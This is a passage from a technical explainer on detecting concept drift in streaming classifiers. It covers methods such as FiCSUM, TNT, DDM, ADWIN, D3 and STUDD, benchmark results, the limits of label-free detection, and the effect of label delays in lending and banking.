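Halstead, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Fingerprinting Concepts in Data Streams with Supervised and Unsupervised Meta-Information*, built a system called FiCSUM for this purpose. It summarizes a stretch of the stream as a "fingerprint", a list of at least 65 numbers that describe the inputs, the labels and the classifier's errors. A simplified example has five: the error rate, and the mean and importance of each of two inputs. ADWIN monitors how similar recent fingerprints are to that of the current concept. When it raises an alarm, FiCSUM does the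 following:

1. It has each stored classifier label the most recent window of examples, and computes the fingerprint that results.
2. It compares this fingerprint with the one stored for that classifier's concept. The concept qualifies if the similarity is within two standard deviations of its usual value.
3. It brings back the classifier of the most similar qualifying concept, or starts a new one if none qualifies.
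4. It repeats the selection one window later, because the first window may still contain examples from before the change.

The fingerprint includes many statistics because any single one can fail to separate two concepts. Two very different classifiers may have the same error rate on a given window, and statistics of the inputs cannot distinguish concepts that differ only in their labels. On eight of 11 datasets, the combined fingerprint separated concepts better than the error rate, the label-based features or the input-based features did alone. On two artificial datasets, the error rate alone did far better.

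Each concept in these tests appeared nine times with the same definition. In the real datasets, successive appearances even shared some examples. Recurring events outside the laboratory, such as election campaigns, rarely repeat so closely.

A simplified system that stores only error rates can reuse an outdated filter or reject a mostly sound one. Suppose the old campaign filter was usually wrong on 6% of comments, with a standard deviation of one point between windows, so the system accepts anything from 4% to 8%. If a new rule has reversed the right answer on 1.5% of comments, all of which the filter used to get right, its error rate is now 7.5%. The system accepts the filter, and the outdated rule comes back into use. Further training may correct those mistakes, but it also overwrites the stored version of the earlier campaign. If the rule affects 3% of comments, the system rejects the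 filter and trains a new one from scratch, although the old one is as accurate as before on the other 97%. The system then stores two nearly identical campaigns, which will be hard to tell apart next time.

*Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) describes TNT, a program that keeps old examples instead of old classifiers and regularly builds a new decision tree from its stored data. At each branching point, TNT checks whether an example's arrival time predicts its label better than any input does, by a set margin. If it does, TNT divides the examples at that point into periods and compares each period's mix of labels with that of the latest period. It drops the periods that differ significantly and keeps the rest, however old they are, so last winter's examples can be used again this winter.

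Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that this can fail. Suppose moderators used to flag one half of the comments in some group and now flag the other half instead. The mix of labels is the same, so TNT keeps old examples whose labels are now all wrong. They propose training a small model on the latest period and testing it on the older ones, which takes more computing.

### Change in one region of the inputs

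TNT makes this comparison separately in each branch because drift often affects only some inputs. Gower-Winter and Krempl illustrate this with a stream that has one input and one moment of change. Afterward, examples appear in a previously empty range of values, labels reverse in another range, and the remaining two ranges stay the same. The model should learn the new range, forget its old examples only where the labels have reversed, and keep the rest. DDM raises a single alarm for the whole stream without distinguishing between these ranges, and the usual response is to discard the whole model.

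In *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams*, Aguiar and Cano (2023) classify drift by how many classes it affects and by whether it replaces the whole distribution of a class or only adds to it. They built 2,760 test streams using this scheme because most earlier comparisons used two classes and changes that affected the whole stream. They note that even very subtle local drift can ruin predictions in part of the input space.

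Changes confined to a small group are hard to detect mostly because the other data dilute them. Suppose 2% of comments are about a local football club, and the filter's error rate on them jumps from 5% to 50%. The total error rate rises by only 0.9 points, and it takes about 5,300 comments for that rise to equal three standard deviations. A monitor for football comments alone could check them in groups of ten and raise an alarm at four or more errors. At the old error rate, about one group in 1,000 would trigger the alarm by chance, compared with 83% of groups at the new rate. Ten football comments arrive in about 500 comments overall, so this monitor could detect the change much sooner. As with the separate detectors for sport and politics, though, someone has to choose the group in advance.

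### The Window Dilemma

*The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) objects more generally that a detector, which compares samples from two stretches of time, can only be as good as the choice of those stretches. To compare the distribution at the start of a window with the one at the end, the detector has to split the window so that it gets a fair sample of each. Nobody can say where that split should be without already knowing how the data changed.

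Their example is a stream of values from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The mean starts at 0 and rises by 1 every ten time steps, reaching 10 at step 100. The first and last distributions are therefore ten standard deviations apart and hardly overlap. If the detector splits the window in the middle, the older half has an average of about 2 and the newer half about 7, and both halves are more spread out than the original distributions. If it splits after the first ten steps, the older part represents the start correctly, but the newer part mixes everything that followed and has an average of about 5. If it splits near the end, the newer part represents the end correctly, but the older part mixes everything that came before. Wherever the split falls, the two averages differ by about 5, half the true change.

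This shows that an alarm is a poor guide to the size and timing of a slow change. It is weaker evidence that the alarm would be wrong, since something did change, and Gower-Winter and colleagues say a detector might well pick it up. Regular cycles illustrate their point better. If weekend readers write differently from weekday readers, a detector that compares Saturday with Friday will find drift every week, while one that compares whole weeks will find none. Whether this difference counts as drift depends on what the alarm is for.

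Records of real streams seldom show when drift occurred, so researchers usually cannot check whether an alarm was correct. Many instead check whether a model predicts better with a detector than without one. Gower-Winter and colleagues also argue that it is a fallacy to infer from better predictions that the alarms were correct. Even if correct alarms improve accuracy, the improvement may have another cause, because retraining on recent data may help at any time. A correct alarm can also make accuracy worse for a while if the new model has too few examples to learn from.

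They conclude that drift detection is "ill-posed", which seems too strong for detection in general. ADWIN's theorem, for example, precisely defines a false alarm for independent errors, and researchers can test a detector on data they have altered themselves. But the criticism applies to many claims that a detector found drift in a particular real dataset.

### The experiment on 11 streams

Gower-Winter and colleagues then tested whether detectors improve predictions in practice. They used 11 real or partly real streams of 1,600 to 581,012 examples, with tasks such as forecasting weather and classifying insects. Each method predicted a label, then immediately received the correct one. They combined DDM, ADWIN and other detectors with simple classifiers, including the Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as examples arrive. The tree restarted from scratch after each alarm.

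For comparison, they used random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees and have no drift detection. They retrained one forest on only the latest batch of examples and another on all past data. They did this every 50 examples on most streams, and every 500 or 5,000 on three of the largest. They also included a rule that repeats the last label. The table gives the median rank among all 22 methods and the accuracy on the New South Wales electricity prices that Gama, Medas and colleagues had used in 2004.

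| Method | Median rank | Accuracy on electricity prices |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive random forest, with built-in detectors | 2 | 88.3% |
| Random forest, retrained on all past data | 3 | 78.2% |
| Random forest, retrained on the latest batch | 4 | 81.9% |
| Hoeffding tree with DDM | 9 | 86.1% |
| Hoeffding tree with ADWIN | 12 | 83.9% |
| Hoeffding tree, reset every 60 examples | 13 | 86.0% |
| Hoeffding tree alone | 13 | 80.2% |
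| Repeat the last label | 22 | 84.8% |

Plain retrained forests ranked well above single trees with DDM or ADWIN, but a forest is usually a stronger classifier than a single tree, so this comparison doesn't isolate the detector's effect. Adding DDM to a Hoeffding tree raised accuracy by more than four points on five of the 11 streams and lowered it by more than one point on only one. A forest with detectors for its individual trees had the best median rank. However, when it could update only as often as the plain forests, its accuracy on electricity prices fell from 88.3% to 81.1%, slightly below that of the forest retrained on the latest batch.

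The scheduled reset is a useful control because it does not depend on the data. On electricity prices, it did as well as DDM. On an insect stream with sudden changes, it reached only 40.0%, compared with 54.9% for a tree that never reset and 60.5% with DDM. A tree that restarts every 60 examples has little chance to learn six classes, so avoiding unnecessary resets helped on this stream.

Gower-Winter and Krempl later compared single trees with single trees on 24 streams, which removes the advantage of forests. Among 17 methods, the Hoeffding tree had a mean rank (lower is better) of 8.2 with DDM, 8.7 with ADWIN and 11.6 alone. An ordinary decision tree, retrained every 50 examples on the latest 500, had a mean rank of 5.2. But simple retraining also depends on a well-chosen window. When the same kind of tree learned from only the latest 50 examples, its mean rank was 10.9, worse than the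 Hoeffding tree with either detector.

### Why electricity prices flatter detectors

Predicting that each label will match the previous one ranked last overall, but on electricity prices it beat ADWIN and both retrained forests. It did well there because the labels are autocorrelated, so each tends to match the ones just before it. If the price is above its recent average at 10:00, it probably still is at 10:30. The label changes only about once every six or seven half-hours.

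If a detector raises a false alarm in the middle of such a run, the new model learns from a few recent examples, most of which have the same label, so it predicts that label and is usually right. The false alarm improves accuracy even though the relation between inputs and labels has not changed. A detector that gives many false alarms may even lead to better accuracy than a more careful one. Gower-Winter and colleagues observe that detectors that raise alarms more often tend to lead to better accuracy, up to a point.

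Their source on autocorrelation is Indrė Žliobaitė's 2013 paper *How good is the electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*. The scheduled reset comes from *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* (2017) by Albert Bifet, one of ADWIN's designers.

The advantage also depends on getting labels immediately. Gower-Winter and Krempl measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On electricity prices, the tree with DDM scored 0.61, slightly less than the 0.63 for repeating the last label. When the tree could update only every 50 half-hours (about once a day), its score fell to 0.45.

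### Tests with a known moment of change

Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, tested detectors' alarms directly. They shuffled seven real datasets, which removes any existing drift and autocorrelation, then introduced one change at a random point in each trial. They ran 50 trials for each dataset and type of change. An alarm counted as correct only if it came after the change began and before a deadline set some time after the change ended.

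They used four types of change, each in a sudden and a gradual version:

- **Filtering:** examples with a high value for one input disappear.
- **Permutation:** the input columns change places.
- **Class frequency:** one class becomes rarer.
- **Label swap:** one class takes the label of another.

The F1 score combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of changes that the detector caught. The researchers chose each detector's settings using the other six datasets, to avoid tuning it on its own test data. The table gives average ranks among 14 detectors, where lower is better. SEED, which also monitors errors, was one of the two most consistent performers.

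| Change | ADWIN, sudden | ADWIN, gradual | DDM, sudden | DDM, gradual | SEED, sudden | SEED, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 4.1 | 6.0 | 7.3 | 6.1 | 4.4 | 5.9 |
| Permutation | 7.6 | 11.2 | 11.4 | 9.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Class frequency | 4.1 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| Label swap | 7.1 | 7.9 | 9.9 | 8.1 | 1.1 | 1.9 |

ADWIN ranked above DDM on every type of sudden change. On gradual change, DDM ranked clearly higher for permutation and class frequency, and the two ranked almost equally on the other types. Most detectors had lower F1 scores on gradual change, so DDM's better ranks there don't mean that gradual change is easier for it to detect. Cerqueira and colleagues mention EDDM among their methods but give no rank for it, so we can't tell from these results whether it deserves its reputation for detecting gradual change.

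Shuffling makes it possible to check the alarms, but it also removes the bursts of errors and daily cycles that can cause false alarms in live systems. Detectors may therefore look more reliable in this test than they would in use. Each trial also contained only one change, and labels arrived immediately.

Khan and Sadaoui took the more common approach and measured how well models predicted after retraining. They tested 15 methods on six artificial and two real streams, using AUC, a score on which 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. With Hoeffding trees, detectors that monitor errors averaged 0.58 to 0.60 on gradual change. EDDM scored highest at 0.60, but its lead was too small to mean much. On several artificial streams, these combinations scored close to 0.5, while the adaptive random forest scored 0.96 or more. The trees had evidently failed to relearn the task, so those scores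 are weak evidence about the timing of the alarms. Khan and Sadaoui also did not compare the detectors with a model that ignores drift or retrains on a schedule, so their results cannot show whether any detector was worth having.

The two evaluations support parts of the case against detectors. Khan and Sadaoui, like Gower-Winter and colleagues, found that the choice of classifier mattered much more than that of detector. Cerqueira and colleagues also reject accuracy after retraining as a test of detection, because it mixes the quality of the alarms with the model's ability to adapt. Their results fit that view, since detectors with almost identical accuracy scores in Khan and Sadaoui's test can differ widely when scored against known change points. For instance, ADWIN and EWMA charts both score about 0.60 on gradual change in Khan and Sadaoui's test, but EWMA ranks well below ADWIN in all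 eight of Cerqueira and colleagues' comparisons.

### Reasons to keep a detector

Frequent retraining needs stored data and computing power, while DDM needs only a few running figures. Retraining every 50 examples on the electricity data means building about 900 models. On the largest stream, a test of TNT took about 50 hours, even though Gower-Winter and Krempl limited its training set to 10,000 examples. They accept that trees that learn one example at a time still suit small devices with little memory. An organization may also have to test and approve each new model before using it, and then it needs a reason to retrain at a particular time.

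Alarms can be useful to people even when retraining is easy. Halstead and colleagues argue that tracking concepts is useful in itself. For example, if a pattern has appeared only during storms, its return suggests that a storm is likely. On the news site, an alarm might lead someone to ask whether the moderators have received new instructions. A filter that retrains every night would learn the new labels, and the policy team might never hear of the change.

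Anyone buying a detector for this purpose needs evidence other than the accuracy figures that most studies report. A false alarm on the electricity data may improve the next day's predictions, but on the news site it sends someone to look for a change that never happened. Gower-Winter and colleagues want methods that show where and how the data changed as well as when, which would also give whoever receives the alarm a place to start looking.

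## Detecting drift without labels

Suppose the news site stops paying moderators to read every comment. The filter still classifies each one, but no labels arrive, so DDM and ADWIN have no error stream to monitor. The log contains only the inputs, the filter's predictions and, with most classifiers, a probability for each prediction. Researchers call a detector that uses only this data "unsupervised". It may compare old inputs with new ones, monitor the model's outputs, or compare the model with a second model that imitates it.

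Many organizations have to wait for true labels. *Learning from Evolving Feature and Label Streams* (Krempl and Spiliopoulou, 2013) gives the example of credit scoring, where a lender with long-term loans may wait years to learn which borrowers repaid. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025), written at American Express, adapts control charts, which DDM also builds on, to very large datasets whose true labels are not immediately available.

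### Comparing one input at a time

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares two samples of a single number, such as the age of the account behind each comment. For any age a, let F_old(a) be the share of older comments that come from accounts of age a or less, and let F_new(a) be the same share for newer comments. The test looks for the largest gap between the two:

D = max over a of |F_old(a) − F_new(a)|

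With m comments in the older sample and n in the newer one, it reports a difference if

D > s(α) sqrt((m + n)/(mn)).

Here α is the accepted chance of a false alarm in one comparison, and s(α) comes from a standard table. For α = 5%, s(α) is about 1.36.

Suppose each sample has 500 comments. Accounts no more than 30 days old wrote 20% of the comments in the older sample and 31% in the newer one, and the gap is no wider at any other age cutoff. D is then 0.11, which exceeds the limit of 0.086, so the test detects a change. With only 100 comments in each sample, the limit would be 0.19 and the test would not detect a change from the same gap.

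A detector that tests 50 recorded properties of comments, each at the 5% level, will constantly give false alarms. The usual remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of properties, so that each test runs at 0.1%. The limit for 500 comments then rises to 0.12, and the influx of new accounts no longer triggers an alarm.

Testing each input separately also misses changes in how inputs combine. Suppose half of all comments contain a link and half come from new accounts. At first, links are equally common in comments from new and old accounts. Later, every comment from a new account contains a link and no comment from an old account does. The distribution of each input is unchanged. *Request-and-Reverify* (Yu, Wang and Príncipe, 2018) defends separate tests with Sklar's theorem, which splits a joint distribution into the distributions of the single inputs and a function that describes how they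 depend on each other. The paper infers that if no single input changes, the joint distribution probably doesn't either. But the theorem gives no reason to expect the dependence to stay fixed, and in this example only the dependence changes.

A test based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can compare all inputs together. Using a measure of how similar any two comments are, it adds the average similarity among older comments to the average among newer ones, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the groups. The result is close to zero if the groups come from the same distribution. To find out how large the result could be by chance, the detector shuffles the comments between the groups many times and recalculates it each time. In their survey, Hinder and colleagues prefer this shuffling to a formula-based limit, which tends to be less robust.

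### D3 and the classifier that dates the data

If a classifier can tell last month's comments from this month's, the two groups must differ. Gözüaçık, Büyükçakır and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection with a Discriminative Classifier*, turned this idea into a detector called D3. With its default settings, it works as follows:

1. It collects 110 inputs in order of arrival.
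2. It marks the oldest 100 as "old" and the latest 10 as "new".
3. It trains logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to separate the two groups.
4. It computes the classifier's AUC, which here is the chance that a random new example gets a higher "new" score than a random old one.
5. If the AUC is at least 0.70, it declares drift and discards the oldest 100 inputs. Otherwise it discards the oldest 10.
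6. It waits until the window is full again and repeats the check.

The detector has to score the classifier on held-out examples. Otherwise, a classifier that had memorized ten new examples would look like evidence of drift. With so few new examples, chance alone also pushes the AUC to 0.70 or above in about 2% of checks on an unchanging stream, by a rough calculation. If the detector checks every ten examples, it raises a false alarm about every 500 examples.

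Hoeffding trees with D3 had the best average rank for accuracy across four real and four artificial streams, ahead of ADWIN, DDM and EDDM, though ADWIN did better on three of the artificial ones. D3 used no labels to detect drift, but the trees received the correct label after every prediction and kept learning from it. Among the real streams other than Rialto, D3's largest lead over DDM was on electricity prices (86.7% against 79.3%). As the previous section explained, frequent restarts can improve accuracy on that stream even when nothing has changed.

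Logistic regression also limits what D3 can find. If accounts used to be of medium age and are now either very new or very old, a linear score that rises or falls with age cannot separate the earlier accounts from the current ones. Gözüaçık and colleagues acknowledge this and propose trying nonlinear classifiers. A more flexible classifier can find more kinds of change, but it needs more than ten new examples to do so reliably.

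### Monitoring outputs and confidence

A detector can monitor the model's outputs instead of its inputs. *STUDD* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) describes the method in *Change with Delayed Labeling* (Žliobaitė, 2010) as comparing the classifier's decisions or probabilities in an earlier and a later window, using the KS test or a similar one. If the comment filter flagged 20% of one block of 1,000 comments and 25% of the next, the difference is about 2.7 standard errors, which is more than chance easily explains. The method needs only one test however many inputs there are, and it ignores changes in inputs that the model doesn't use.

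A model's confidence gives a more detailed signal than its decisions. One of the two detectors in *Request-and-Reverify* computes an uncertainty score for each prediction. With two possible labels, the score is sqrt(2)(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to its chosen label. A prediction made with 90% confidence scores 0.14, and one made with 60% confidence scores 0.57. The detector raises an alarm when the running average rises by more than the bound from Hoeffding's inequality. It then requests labels for examples around the alarm and runs a second test on them to confirm the alarm or reject it as false. Because the system requests labels only after a first alarm, it cannot detect a change that doesn't trigger one.

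MD3, which Sethi and Kantardzic introduced in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017), tracks the share of examples that fall in the classifier's region of uncertainty. For the comment filter, this region might be a "flag" probability between 40% and 60%. If the share of comments in it rises from 3% to 8%, the filter is having trouble deciding on more of them. In tests on ten datasets, four of them from cybersecurity, MD3 gave significantly fewer false alarms than detectors based on inputs and performed comparably to a detector with all the labels.

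Neither method detects drift when the model makes wrong predictions with high confidence. Suppose readers start using a friendly word as an insult. The filter gives these comments a 99% probability of being harmless, so its average uncertainty falls and the number of comments scored near 50% does not rise.

### STUDD and the student model

STUDD borrows a technique that engineers use to compress large models, in which a small "student" learns to reproduce the answers of a large "teacher". Here the student's job is to show when the teacher is receiving unfamiliar inputs:

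1. The engineer trains the main model, the teacher, on an initial batch of labeled data.
2. The teacher predicts a label for each input in that batch.
3. The student trains on the same inputs, with the teacher's predictions in place of the true labels.
4. In use, both models classify each new input. The system records a 1 if they disagree and a 0 if they agree.
5. An ordinary error-based detector, such as the Page-Hinkley test, monitors this stream of ones and zeros.

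Suppose the student normally disagrees with the comment filter on 2% of comments. A new video game comes out, and a fifth of all comments are now about it. The game's vocabulary is unfamiliar to both models, and they disagree on 12% of those comments. The overall disagreement rate rises to 4%, which the detector treats like a doubling of the error rate.

Disagreement is an indirect sign of error. If both models make the same errors on the new vocabulary, they agree, and the detector raises no alarm. They may also disagree more often because the student imitates the filter poorly in that region, even though the filter is right. In tests on 19 streams, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues found STUDD useful for capturing drift and more conservative than other methods.

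They hypothesize that drift in the probabilities of the labels given the inputs may also disturb the agreement between the two models. But they say a detector without labels has only P(X) to work with. Both statements can be true only if the inputs change as well.

### Why unlabeled data cannot reveal real drift

All of these detectors compute their figures from the inputs. As long as nobody retrains the filter, its prediction, its confidence and the student's answer all depend only on the comment. The SINE1 data from the 2004 tests of DDM contain a kind of drift that these detectors therefore can't detect.

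Suppose the points fall uniformly over a square with sides of length 1, those below the sine curve are labeled positive, and a classifier has learned the curve perfectly. Later, every label reverses, but the distribution of the points stays the same. The table assumes that a student model disagrees with the classifier on 1% of points.

| Quantity | Before the reversal | After the reversal |
|---|---|---|
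| Points below the curve | 46% | 46% |
| Points that the classifier calls positive | 46% | 46% |
| Disagreement between classifier and student | 1% | 1% |
| Classifier's error rate | 0% | 100% |

To see that no cleverer method could do better, let A be any procedure that reads n inputs and then either raises an alarm or doesn't. It may use trained models and random numbers, provided that they don't depend on the new labels. Compare a stream in which the labels reverse with one in which nothing changes. The n inputs have the same joint distribution in both, so

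P(A raises an alarm | labels reverse) = P(A raises an alarm | nothing changes).

The right-hand side is A's false-alarm rate. If A gives a false alarm in 1% of such runs, it also detects the reversal in 1% of runs, which is no better than raising an alarm at random 1% of the time. Reading more inputs doesn't help, because the two sides are equal for every n.

The argument applies to any change in P(Y|X) that doesn't change the distribution of the inputs. In the first section's example, the filter's error rate rose from 5% to 16% when moderators came to tolerate most links, and no number of unlabeled comments could have revealed the rise. An alarm set to go off at 11 or more errors in a random sample of 100 freshly labeled comments would catch it about 94% of the time and give a false alarm about 1% of the time.

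Researchers who build label-free detectors generally accept that only changes in P(X) are detectable without labels. Gözüaçık and colleagues say that D3 cannot detect a change in P(Y|X) alone, and *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites Greco and colleagues (2024) for the general rule.

### What counts as a valid detector

*On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2023) defines a detector as valid for a set of streams if, given enough data, its highest probability of an alarm on any stream without drift is below its lowest probability of an alarm on any stream with drift. A detector is universal if it is valid for all possible streams. The SINE1 example shows that an input-only detector cannot be universal for real drift, because it is equally likely to raise an alarm on two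 streams, only one of which has real drift.

A universal detector does exist for drift in P(X). Such drift means that inputs depend statistically on their arrival time, which general independence tests can check for. DAWIDD runs such a test on a whole block of data, so nobody has to choose where to split the window, although it usually needs more data than a method that compares two windows. The same approach works for the joint distribution P(X, Y) if labels are available, because the detector can treat the label as another input.

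Even with labels, no detector can reliably detect every change in P(Y|X) alone. In comment moderation, for example, no two comments are exactly alike. If moderators left one comment up last year and flagged a similar one today, either their rule has changed or the small difference in wording matters under the old rule. To choose between these explanations, a detector has to assume something about how smoothly the right answer varies with the input. Detecting real drift in general therefore requires both labels and such an assumption.

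Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues suggest finding candidate change points in the data first, then testing whether P(Y|X) changed there. They tried an unsupervised detector, ShapeDD, on streams built from six datasets. It caught the one real drift in each stream in 66% to 100% of runs, depending on the dataset, and seldom gave an alarm where nothing had changed. These results are weaker evidence for the method than they appear, because the streams were built so that the inputs changed at the same moment as the labels. If only the labels had changed, ShapeDD could have detected the drift no more often than it gives false alarms.

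### Alarms that do not concern the model

Detectors can also raise an alarm when the inputs have changed but the classifier's accuracy has not. For example, SINE1 before the reversal could have a third input that has no bearing on the label, with values spread uniformly between 0 and 1 at first and between 0.5 and 1.5 later. The largest gap for the KS test would be 0.5, above the limit of 0.27 for two samples of only 50 points. For D3, ranking the points by this input alone would give an AUC of about 0.88. Both detectors should raise an alarm quickly, although the classifier still makes no mistakes.

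On the news site, a software update might change how the system records a reader's device. An alarm would be strictly correct, since the monitored distribution did change, but an engineer who retrains the model in response throws away sound training data. If the log has 50 inputs and each changes for some such reason once a year, the engineers get an alarm almost every week.

If a model ignores the third input, a detector that monitors the model's outputs would not raise an alarm when that input changes. This probably helps explain why MD3 gave fewer false alarms than input-based methods. Missing such changes is a drawback for anyone who wants to know about every change in the data, including a fault in a sensor that the current model does not use.

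### When inputs and answers change together

Label-free detectors can still be useful because P(X) and P(Y|X) often change together. *Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, 2024) points out that many methods presented as concept drift detectors monitor only P(X) and rely on this assumption. Žliobaitė examined when change is detectable if labels are delayed. As Krempl and Spiliopoulou summarize her answer, it is detectable when the change in P(X) is related to a change in P(Y|X). They note that these detectors can raise a needless alarm when only the inputs change, and miss the change when only the right answers do.

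The assumption that a change in the inputs signals a change in their relationship to the labels is most plausible when one cause affects both, as with December shopping and card fraud. A worn sensor produces lower readings, and each reading now corresponds to a different true value. A spam campaign introduces new phrases and new reasons to flag them. In such cases, a change in the hidden context that Widmer and Kubat described can be detected in the inputs.

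The assumption that drift will show up in the inputs is least plausible when the change begins with the labels. New instructions to moderators can change how they label a comment without changing what readers write. In a recession, loan applicants may fill in their forms much as before and then default more often. *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (2024) warns that the presence and severity of data drift and concept drift do not always correlate, so a large change in the inputs need not mean a large change in the labels.

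An organization with old labeled data can check how well the assumption has held for its own system. Suppose an input monitor would have raised 12 alarms over the past three years, and the error rate rose after four of them and twice more without an alarm. Two thirds of the alarms would have been needless, and the monitor would have missed a third of the rises. Krempl and Spiliopoulou describe a more ambitious version, "drift mining", which looks in past data for a stable relationship between changes in P(X) and changes in P(Y|X), then uses it to update the model from new inputs before their labels arrive. This fails if the next change doesn't follow the old pattern.

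### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods try to estimate the model's error rate instead of only detecting change. The simplest method is to average the model's confidence over its predictions. In the first section's example, the comment filter was right on 85% of comments with a link and 97.5% of the rest. If it reports exactly those probabilities as its confidence, its average confidence falls from 95% to 92.5% when links become twice as common, which matches the rise in its error rate from 5% to 7.5%.

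This works because P(Y|X) has stayed the same and the reported probabilities are right for each kind of comment. Being right on average isn't enough. If the filter reports 90% confidence for both sport and politics but is right on 95% of sport comments and 85% of politics comments, the estimate is correct while the two topics are equally common. Once politics makes up 80% of comments, accuracy falls to 87%, but the estimate stays at 90%.

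Another approach assumes label shift, in which P(X|Y) stays fixed while the mix of labels changes. On the news site, abusive comments would become more common but look the same as before. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (Evans and G'Sell, 2020) develops tests for this shift that run as unlabeled data arrive. Unlike the reversal in SINE1, label shift changes the distribution of the inputs whenever abusive comments look different from the rest.

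The same assumption allows an estimate of the error rate. At the start, moderators flag 19% of comments. Of those, 89.5% contain a link, compared with 3.7% of the others. If the share that moderators would flag becomes p, the share with a link should be

0.895p + 0.037(1 − p).

Suppose links now appear in 36.3% of comments. Solving for p gives 38%, twice the old share. The filter flags exactly the comments with links, so it should miss 10.5% of that 38% and wrongly flag 3.7% of the other 62%, for an error rate of 6.3%.

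The average-confidence method gives 7.0% for the same comments. Each calculation is correct if its assumption holds, but the unlabeled data cannot show which one does. The table adds a case in which links have become more common and moderators now tolerate most of them. In every row, 36.3% of comments have a link.

| What has changed | Moderators flag, with link | Moderators flag, without link | Filter's error rate |
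|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift: more abusive comments | 93.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| Virtual drift: more links, same rules | 85% | 2.5% | 7.0% |
| More links, and moderators tolerate most | 30% | 2.5% | 27.0% |

An accuracy estimate without labels is therefore only as reliable as the assumption behind it. The engineers could reasonably use it to decide where to look first after the inputs change, but not to confirm that the filter still meets an agreed limit on errors, because the estimated error rate could still be 6% or 7% when a quarter of the filter's decisions are wrong.

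### A few labels at Ericsson

Pham, Premkumar and colleagues tested a compromise, CDSeer, at the telecommunications company Ericsson. Like STUDD, it uses a second model, the "inspector", to classify the same inputs as the deployed model, while an error-based detector monitors how often their predictions differ. But CDSeer keeps training the inspector on new labels. It groups recent inputs into clusters, experts label a sample of at most about 1% of them, and CDSeer spreads those labels to similar inputs. If the right answers have changed, the inspector learns the new ones and its predictions start to differ from the deployed model's, even when the inputs look the same.

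Ericsson's engineers wanted such a system because an earlier method needed labels for 5% of the data on average, and sometimes for all of it. It also required them one at a time and without warning, whereas the experts preferred to label a batch when it suited them. On an Ericsson dataset, CDSeer improved precision, the share of alarms that were correct, by 57.1% over the earlier method, with 99% fewer labels. It performed comparably to a detector that had every label. The dataset is proprietary, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison.

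Spreading labels relies on similar inputs having the same correct label, so CDSeer may miss a new rule that divides a cluster if the sampled inputs all fall on one side of the divide. The inspector also stays fixed between batches of labels, like STUDD's student, so CDSeer cannot detect a change in P(Y|X) alone until the experts have labeled some of the affected inputs.

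## Labels that come late, cover only some cases or are altered by the system

Ericsson's experts could label an input at any time, but a lender has to wait until the borrower repays or defaults, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A hospital that acts on a warning may prevent the predicted event, which makes a correct warning look wrong. Both the lender and the hospital do get labels, and a detector such as DDM or ADWIN will run on them, but its alarms come late or don't mean what they would if the labels were complete and unaffected by the system.

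### A year between the loan and its label

Suppose a lender uses a model to choose borrowers and makes 1,000 loans a month. It earns $100 when a borrower repays and loses $600 when one defaults. It learns the outcome a year after making the loan. The default rate has long been 10%, which leaves an average profit of $30 a loan. Then a recession raises the rate to 20% among new borrowers, and the average loan loses $40.

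The error rate makes the same jump here as in the earlier comparison of DDM and ADWIN. There, after 10,000 stable examples, ADWIN needed about 180 new labels to detect the change and DDM needed about 640. The table shows how many loans the lender makes at the higher default rate before it can respond.

| | ADWIN | DDM |
|---|---|---|
| Lender learns the outcome at once | 180 | 640 |
| Lender learns the outcome after a year | 12,180 | 12,640 |
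| The same, plus a month to test and approve a new model | 13,180 | 13,640 |

ADWIN would avoid more than two thirds of the loans that DDM lets through if labels were immediate, but less than 4% of them if labels came a year late. In the latter case, the lender has already lost about $490,000 by the time of the alarm. Even a perfect detector that needed only one label would raise the alarm 12,000 loans too late. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* puts the label delay in consumer credit at 12 to 36 months, so a year is at the short end.

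If borrowers pay in monthly installments, some defaults show up early, but repayment is certain only at the end. Six months after issuing 1,000 loans, the lender might know of 50 defaults and no completed repayments. A monitor that counted labels as they came in would show an error rate of 100%. The lender can avoid this by comparing groups of loans at the same age. If a quarter of all defaults normally happen in the first three months, 1,000 loans produce about 25 by then, and 50 if the default rate doubles. That difference is about five standard deviations, so the lender could respond after roughly four months instead of more than 12. This comparison would still miss a change that affects only later payments.

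Delay can also distort accuracy figures. Grzenda, Gomes and Bifet, in *Performance measures for evolving predictions under delayed labelling classification*, point out that a model that keeps learning can revise its prediction before the label arrives, so its accuracy depends on which prediction counts. For a loan, only the first prediction matters, because the money is lent before any later one is made. In their test on electricity prices, where predictions were due at least a day ahead, the most accurate method just before the labels arrived was the rule that repeats the last known label.

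### The 38-day delay at BGL BNP Paribas

In *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues measured how delays affect retraining at a bank, BGL BNP Paribas. Labels there typically take ten days to arrive, and a new model then spends 28 days in checks before it goes live. The model handles about 5,300 transactions every ten days, so after the data that reveal a change, the old model decides about 20,000 more transactions in the 38 days before it is replaced.

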